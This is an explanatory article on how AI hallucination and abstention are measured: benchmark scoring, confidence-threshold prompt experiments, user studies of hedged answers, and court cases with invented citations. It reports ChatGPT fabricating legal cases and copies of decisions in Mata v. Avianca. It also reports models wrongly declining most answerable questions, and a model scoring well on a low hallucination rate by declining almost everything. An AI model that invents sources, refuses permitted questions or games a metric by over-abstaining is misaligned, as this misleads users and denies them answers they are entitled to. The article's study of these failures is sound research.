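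The 24% figure describes models from mid-2025 or earlier, and it doesn't show that reasoning training must have this effect. After Liang and colleagues included unanswerable problems in such training, their model declined unanswerable questions far more often. But models still had this weakness in 2026. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on a different set of questions, and the models declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

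### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

A test of how a model handles gaps in its own knowledge needs hard questions that do have answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A program based on a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

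Each reply counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If *C*, *W*, *P* and *N* are the numbers of these replies, the test's three measures are

accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *P* + *N*)

hallucination rate = *W* / (*W* + *P* + *N*)

index = 100 × (*C* − *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *P* + *N*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct, rather than among all answers. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Its scoring is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each error, or an answer threshold of 50%.

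A model's accuracy can improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out in September. Its accuracy was 67.2%, the highest the company had measured, compared with 65.4% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. But its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. This increase matched the 1.8-point gain in accuracy, and the model's index stayed at about 43. Whether the change is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

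Scores on the index have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a score of 4.8. Artificial Analysis attributed that lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13. Only four of the 40 models tested by then had a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have ranked fifth with a score of 0.

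By September 2026 the best index was 44. Artificial Analysis then replaced the test with a version of 3,000 questions, leaving out those that had become so easy that they no longer helped distinguish between models. It publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the models should do better on those. Across 86 models, the average score was only 0.2 points higher on the private questions than on the public ones.

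### Knowing more or guessing less

On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the highest index, now called the net score, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable 5.1 again has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. If its accuracy is *a*, then

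*a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54,

which gives an accuracy of about 59%, with just under 5% of the questions answered wrongly. Carbon either declined or only partly answered the other 37%, compared with 10% for Fable 5.1.

The same replies can be scored with other penalties, by subtracting the penalty times the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones:

| Penalty for an error | Answer threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
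|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon if there is no penalty for errors, but Carbon wins easily if the penalty is 3 points per error. They tie at a penalty of about 0.54 points. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz and can check the answers afterwards might prefer Fable 5.1, while someone looking up a drug dose should prefer Carbon.

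Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the three highest, so it is at most 46, which means Argon answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 therefore scores at least about 20 points higher than Argon. With a penalty of 3, Argon scores higher than Fable 5.1 if Argon answered more than one question in eight correctly, which is likely for a leading company's model.

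Rescoring assumes that the models would give the same replies under the new rules. They were not told that an error would lose 0 or 3 points, and Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if told about the larger penalty. The table compares what the models did, which may differ from the best they could do under each rule.

A net score well below 100 doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54, and lost most of the other 46 points on questions it didn't fully answer. Leaving partial answers aside, about 93% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. Its headline also described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's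 hallucination rate is lower.

### How to lower a hallucination rate without knowing anything

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The model has only about a billion weights, too few to store much specialist knowledge of law or medicine. A model can reach a rate of 1% by declining to answer almost every question, and a program that always outputs "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

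The hallucination rate can improve when a model withholds correct answers. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and its index is 50. If it also withholds 20 of its correct answers, the rate falls to 10 out of 60, or about 17%, although the user is worse off. The index reflects this loss by falling to 30.

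The reverse can happen too. If the original model learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. It makes no more errors, but its hallucination rate doubles to 50%. A high rate is therefore partly a consequence of knowing a lot, because the few questions that remain are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

This matters for rankings that use the rate directly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 15 of the 100 points in its Intelligence Index to AA-Omniscience, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. The program that always declines would get those 5 points. On the rounded figures, Fable 5.1's score would fall slightly if it turned one abstention in every hundred questions into a right answer, because it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.11 as its hallucination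 rate rose. This combination still discourages blind guessing better than accuracy alone does, but it would be simpler to deduct points for wrong answers.

A low hallucination rate has not always accompanied high general ability either. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta set a record low hallucination rate of 22% in March 2026, but scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, where the leaders scored 57. A month later, Artificial Analysis listed a newer version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, and GPT-5.5 as having the highest accuracy, at 57%.

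### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

A model can't work out when a guess is worth making unless the prompt includes the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose putting the scoring rule in the test prompt, with a threshold *t* that is also the credit for an abstention. For a threshold of 75%, the prompt contains an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, and a statement that an abstention counts as 75% correct.

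This makes the test fairer, because the model doesn't have to guess whether the examiner prefers bold or cautious answers. It also lets researchers ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the threshold rises. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested became more cautious, but not by enough.

A model that abstains often under such a rule is not necessarily following it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on small open models. To follow the rule well, a model must treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A high abstention rate shows only the first of these.

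Moon tested four families of models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in its released form. These 12 versions answered 500 short factual questions, both with the rule as Kalai and colleagues word it and with one line added: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Yet when Moon kept the line and raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, the rate changed by −0.8 percentage points. It should have risen or at least stayed the same, since any answer worth withholding at 50% is also worth withholding at 90%. The table gives the percentage of questions on which some of the models abstained:

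| Model | No rule | Rule, *t* = 50% | Rule, *t* = 90% | Rule and added line, *t* = 50% | Rule and added line, *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 8 | 92 | 94 |
| Average of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 28 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

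A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but this doesn't explain all the results. Mistral and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their abstention rates hardly changed. Without the added line, the 12 versions also had room, but the higher threshold reduced their abstentions by 5.5 points.

Other changes in wording had larger effects than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, the original rule produced 20% abstention, and two paraphrases of it produced 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold produced 55%, and an instruction to be brief produced 9%.

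### Why a high abstention rate does not show judgement

Two systems can abstain equally often but differ in which questions they decline. Suppose each answers 100 of 1,000 questions, an abstention rate of 90%, and scores 1 point for a correct answer, −3 for an error and 0 for an abstention. If one answers only questions it can answer correctly, it scores 100. If the other can answer 40% of the questions correctly but picks its 100 at random, it should get about 40 right and 60 wrong, for a score of about −140.

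With the added line, Moon's models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, but about 82% of those answers were right. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got 35% to 61% right. So they could evidently pick out some answers that were likely to be correct, but they gave about the same small number of answers whether the threshold was 50% or 90%.

These models could have been following the rule but with very low confidence. A model that puts its chance of being right below 50% on almost every question should abstain on almost all of them at each of the three thresholds Moon tested. Moon accepts that most decisions made with the added line fit this explanation. But the confidence would have to be badly wrong. The released OLMo 3 would have to rate 483 of the 500 answers as less than 50% likely to be right, although about a third of those answers were right and a better estimate could have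 identified many of them.

Without the added line, the abstentions don't come from comparing a fixed confidence in each answer with the stated threshold. If they did, a model would never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. On average, the 12 versions made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of the questions, and one version did so on 40%. These reversals don't rule out every form of rule-following, because stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence.

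Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own confidence. The prompt included the model's own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the rule for when to give it. For example, with a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means that the model switches between answering and withholding exactly as the rule requires and 0 means that it ignores the threshold, the average was 0.037. A model that switches gradually would score below 1 even if it understood the rule, but one reasonable gradual response would still score 0.22.

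The models did better when the prompt described the choice without an actual question, averaging 0.182. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a real question. But when they had to decide about their own answers with no probability supplied, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention by only about 3 points. Applying a threshold to a number in the prompt is evidently easier for these models than applying it to their own uncertainty.

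### Applying the threshold outside the model

A separate program can apply the threshold if the model doesn't. Moon used labelled questions to correct each model's P(True) for its answers. A program then let an answer through only if the corrected value was above the threshold. It let through answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, so it became stricter as the threshold rose, as it should.

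At a threshold of 50%, the program clearly beat the added line that offered "I abstain". On the scale where an abstention earns *t*, the program scored 0.092 above a system that always abstains, compared with 0.025 for the added line. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. Like conformal abstention, the program also needed suitable labelled questions. When Moon set it up on one trivia collection and used it on another, with a threshold of 75%, it answered too many questions and did worse than always abstaining.

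Training a model to follow thresholds worked less well. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples that stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%. It should have answered more at 30%, which was not in its training examples, but it answered only 17%. Another version, trained on four thresholds, became steadily more cautious as the threshold rose. But both versions lost nearly all their caution when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words." At a threshold of 75%, this instruction raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to more than 90%.

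Moon tested only open models with at most 32 billion weights, on short factual questions, so the results don't show that leading commercial models ignore thresholds. Kalai et al. and Kumaran et al. both found that larger models do respond to thresholds, though imperfectly. In Kumaran et al.'s experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

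A test can encourage caution by rewarding abstention or by penalizing errors. Giving half a point for abstaining and deducting one point for an error both favor answering only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct, so a model that maximizes its score should behave the same way under either rule.

Zong and colleagues' *I-CALM* (2026), as Moon describes it, found that models' choices of which questions to answer were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's own results, since *t* in Kalai and colleagues' rule is a reward for abstaining and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond mainly to whether abstaining earns anything, and much less to the amount. That would also explain why a line that merely mentions abstention can have such a large effect. In *I-CALM*, an explicit instruction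 to use "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions.

If Moon is right, researchers who change the size of a reward or penalty may wrongly conclude that a model can't abstain, and those who add an "I don't know" option may wrongly conclude that it abstains well. To avoid both mistakes, they have to vary the option and the threshold separately. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers.

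### Deciding which replies are abstentions

All these measures depend on deciding whether a reply is an abstention. This is easy when the reply is "I abstain" and harder when it discusses the question for a paragraph without committing to an answer. In Moon's tests without the added line, a language model graded the replies and classed about 20% of them as abstentions. Only 12.7% of all replies had a phrase such as "I don't know" in their first sentence. For three of the four model families, nearly every abstention had no such phrase there.

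A simple program that searched for such phrases therefore found almost no abstentions in those families. For one reasoning model, the language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase search counted 1%. Moon compared both methods with labels that had been assigned to 240 randomly chosen replies without knowledge of which model wrote them. The language-model grader matched the labels on 97% of these replies, and the phrase search matched them on 84%.

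That supports using a language model as the grader, but a user who asks for someone's birthday and receives four sentences about that person's career may still not realize that the model has declined to answer. A test of how useful abstentions are would also have to check whether users recognize them.

### The case for leaving the rule unstated

A test that states a confidence threshold shows how a model follows an instruction that few users give. People who ask a chatbot for a birthday rarely add that they want an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The released OLMo 3 abstained on 12% of the questions with no rule in the prompt, and on 80% with a stated threshold of 50%. The second figure alone would make the model look cautious, but a user who simply asked a question would usually get a guess.

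Kalai and colleagues reasonably reply that without a stated rule, there is no correct amount of caution. If an examiner decides afterwards to deduct 3 points for each error, a model that guessed at 60% confidence is penalized under a rule it wasn't given. Stated thresholds also have a practical use. A company building a medical help desk can put a threshold in the hidden instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation, and the company needs to know whether the model will follow that threshold.

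To measure the default behaviour that users see, researchers can leave the rule out and publish counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then choose their own penalty, as in the comparison of Fable 5.1 with Carbon. This method avoids rewarding a model for guessing what a particular examiner wants.

Users often reveal how serious an error would be without giving a number. A person who asks for the boiling point of a solvent might be solving a crossword or about to heat a flask of it. Researchers could put the same factual question into both settings, state no threshold, and check whether the model declines more often when an error would be dangerous. The prompts would need to match in length and style, because Moon found that an unrelated line about brevity can change a model's decision. If a model declined more often in the laboratory setting, and mainly where its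 answer would have been wrong, that would be better evidence of judgement than a high abstention rate under a stated rule.

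## What abstention and understanding mean for trust

A system that declines doubtful questions gives its users fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. When allowed to decline, it skips 250 of those questions, 150 that it had got wrong and 100 that it had got right. It now gives 750 answers, 700 of them right, so the accuracy of its answers rises from 80% to about 93%.

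### When losing right answers is worth it

If a right answer adds 1 and an error subtracts *L*, declining changes the system's score from 800 − 200*L* to 700 − 50*L*. The difference is 150*L* − 100, so declining raises the score when *L* is greater than two-thirds. The answer threshold gives the same result, because a penalty of two-thirds corresponds to a threshold of 40%, and the system would have got 40% of the declined questions right.

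In these scores, an abstention counts as leaving users where they were before they asked. If a right answer saves ten minutes of looking something up, the exchange is worth making when a wrong answer wastes more than six minutes and forty seconds. A wrong train time can easily waste more than that. Someone who wants story ideas loses only a few seconds on a bad one, and should prefer the system that answers everything.

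Even when the exchange pays overall, the system may be declining too many questions. Suppose it had a 20% chance of being right on 150 of the 250 questions and a 70% chance on the other 100. It could then decline only the first group:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score if *L* = 0.5 | Score if *L* = 1 | Score if *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 800 | 200 | 700 | 600 | 200 |
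| Decline the worst 150 | 770 | 80 | 730 | 690 | 530 |
| Decline all 250 | 700 | 50 | 675 | 650 | 550 |

With a penalty of 1, declining only the worst 150 is better than declining all 250, which is still better than answering everything. Declining the other 100 makes sense only when the penalty for an error is more than about 2.3 times the credit for a right answer.

The number of right answers a system must withhold to reduce its errors also depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 71% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. For every 1,000 answers,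 that means withholding 390 of the 750 right ones to avoid at most 250 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

If a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one 85% of the time, the loss falls to about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 95% or above. Most results were between 70% and 85% in the studies of realistic factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed. The system with 1,000 questions would score about 81% if it sorted its answers only into "give" and "decline" and ties counted as half. Avoiding 150 errors while withholding 100 right answers is therefore fairly good by current standards.

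Some models wrongly decline far more questions. In one test of factual questions, cited in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate but wrongly declined about 57% of the answerable questions.

### Marking doubtful answers instead of withholding them

Yona and colleagues propose that a model give its doubtful answers but mark them as doubtful. In the example, users would receive 750 answers without a warning and 250 that begin with something like "I'm not sure, but". They would still get all 800 right answers. The hedge should reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. If a model hedged every answer equally, users couldn't tell from the hedges which ones to check.

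This is easier than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report its own uncertainty, not identify which answers are true. But a model that consistently gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia will do so without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can reduce them. The proposal also lets 150 hedged false answers reach users. Whether these do less harm than unhedged errors depends on how people respond to the hedge.

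### What people believe about an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to meet a deadline. Researchers can measure both in experiments.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In the first of two experiments, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They could not see the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

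When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence was a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it.

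In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers told right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations had.

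But honest wording did not improve people's own answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants had no expert knowledge of the subjects, so they had little chance of correcting an error even when they suspected one. Hedged wording is more useful to people who can look the answer up.

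### Whether "I'm not sure" reduces reliance on errors

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Some participants had no AI. The others saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers selected so that half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but".

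| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

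A rough estimate from the averages is that first-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers from about 67% to 52%, while agreement with right answers stayed above 90%. People without the AI gave the same wrong answers about 34% of the time, so the hedges removed a little under half of the extra errors the AI had caused.

However, Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so a hedge didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were about equally accurate when the answer was hedged (75.7%) and when it was plain (73.6%). The hedges may therefore have worked partly as a general warning about the system. They also affected how people handled particular answers, since 34% reported searching the internet after a first-person hedge and 23% after a plain answer in the same group.

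The AI system in the experiment was right only half the time, so the result does not show that people are better off without AI. If the system had been right on 93% of the questions, and people who saw no hedges had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have answered about 90% correctly, compared with 74% for people who worked without AI.

Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting errors. When the marks applied to relations instead, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

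Explanations and sources also affect how much people rely on a system's answers. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But a citation helps people detect errors only if they read the source, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points to other work in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

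### Why users dislike abstentions

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues found that people disliked it more when a system withheld an answer completely. They showed 599 people replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the answers it gave were false by design.

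People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones, and least with abstentions, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. On a five-point satisfaction scale, they rated a bare "I'm unable to answer that question" about 1.2. The rating rose to 1.9 when the system declined only two questions and explained that it had found too little or conflicting information. When it declined four, the explanations made no clear difference.

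Developers who train models on users' ratings could therefore end up rewarding false answers over honest abstentions. But the participants rated replies to questions the researchers had chosen, and none had to act on a false answer about health or money. People who had lost money on a confident error might rate an abstention more highly.

Nahar and colleagues also expected that a system which sometimes declines to answer might seem more careful, leading people to trust its remaining answers more, but they found no such effect. Their experiment couldn't show whether users notice useful caution, because the system declined questions regardless of whether it would have got them wrong. Half of its remaining answers were still false in every group, so the participants were right not to trust them more. A better test would use a system like the one with 1,000 questions, whose accuracy rises from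 80% to 93% when it abstains, and let people discover this by checking some of its answers.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a strong incentive to check what they file, and courts publish their decisions when lawyers fail to. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases.

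The chatbot should have told the lawyers that it could not find a suitable case. Instead, it gave them names, quotations and citations that looked like the result of research. The lawyers share the blame, since they could have looked up each case in a legal database before filing.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. About a year earlier, the number was 129, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Vaquill, a company blog, reports that the database had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States.

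The database includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. With some exceptions, it counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. The count also can't show how often AI tools invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Some of the growth must come from wider use and closer checking by courts, so the growth is not evidence that the tools have become less accurate.

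Legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Suppose that a correct citation saves a lawyer an hour's work worth $300, and that a false one always leads to a $5,000 fine. The penalty is then about 17 times the value of a right answer, so the answer threshold is about 94%. A false citation probably costs less than $5,000 on average, since courts don't catch or fine every one, but the harm to a client could be far greater than the fine.

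Even if a system abstained as well as the one in the worked example, it would not be safe to file its citations unchecked. If each answer has a 93% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a filing with ten citations has about a 50% chance of containing at least one error. Checking a citation takes much less time than finding a case, so a lawyer can use the system to search and still verify every citation it finds. UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

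### Whether a measured error rate is enough for trust

On one view, trusting an AI system requires only that it have a good record on questions like those it will face. A lawyer can use a research tool's error rate to decide how carefully to check it, without a view on whether it understands law. People can likewise trust a digit reader to sort mail without believing that it understands numbers. Chen and colleagues allow that performance may matter most when an AI system is simply a tool.

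The problem with this view is that new questions may not be like the tested ones. A score on AA-Omniscience measures performance on the questions in that test, and a conformal guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Suppose two legal assistants each answer 93% of ordinary questions correctly. After a new law passes, one answers 90% of the questions about it correctly and the other only 40%. If the new law comes up in one question in twenty, their overall accuracies are still about 93% and 90%. A client whose case depends on the new law would learn little from that difference.

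People who think trust requires understanding would say that the first assistant has probably grasped legal principles that also apply to the new law. They could point out that, of the two falling-object programs, only EQUATION can handle a time missing from LOOK-UP's table. Chen and colleagues also describe a system that predicted taxi routes well, although its internal map contained impossible streets. Its record on ordinary routes would give a passenger little reason to trust it when a closed road forces a detour.

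A defender of error rates can answer that we should also test detours and new laws. If an assistant does well on ten recent laws, we have some reason to trust it on the eleventh, whatever happens inside it. This is a good reply, and many developers already test models this way. But it works only if the eleventh law is similar to the other ten in whatever way affects the assistant's answers. Chen and colleagues point out that any claim about a general ability goes beyond the tested cases, and that this is one reason to look at a system's internal workings.

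A high score on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because it usually comes with relevant knowledge, experience and skills. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 can score in the top 10%, but it has no experience of legal practice and may lack the ability to generalize that a high score indicates in people. If so, calling the score proof of understanding would lead people to trust GPT-4 with cases they have no evidence it can handle. The potemkin experiments also give reason for caution, because models often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly.

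Understanding would therefore be a good reason to trust a system in unfamiliar cases, but someone first has to show that the system understands. Evidence from inside a model is not yet reliable enough to replace testing. Chen and colleagues warn that current methods for finding internal representations work only under limited conditions and can mislead. They add that an internal representation of the right law is of little use if a system commonly misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that a person understood gravitation if their brain encoded Newton's law but they kept getting gravitation problems wrong.

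The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. If researchers find an impossible street in the taxi system's map, they can test routes near it instead of choosing detours at random. If the system still finds good routes there, the faulty street may not matter much. If it fails, they have found a danger that its average error rate didn't show, and its makers can have it decline those routes until they fix the map.

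Abstention can make up for some lack of understanding if the system abstains on the questions it would get wrong. A user of LOOK-UP knows to look elsewhere when the table has no entry, but a user of EQUATION gets no warning that its answer for a feather ignores air resistance. The user could reasonably trust LOOK-UP more, whichever program understands falling objects better. Language models rarely have such a clear boundary between what they can and can't answer, and can answer a question about a new law as easily as one about an old law.

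For some purposes, people may want understanding for its own sake. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs for anxiety. People who agree on all the facts about its performance could still disagree about whether to allow it, because they differ on what it means to understand a patient. A low rate of harmful prescriptions would address the worry about safety but would not satisfy a patient who wants a psychiatrist that knows what anxiety feels like.
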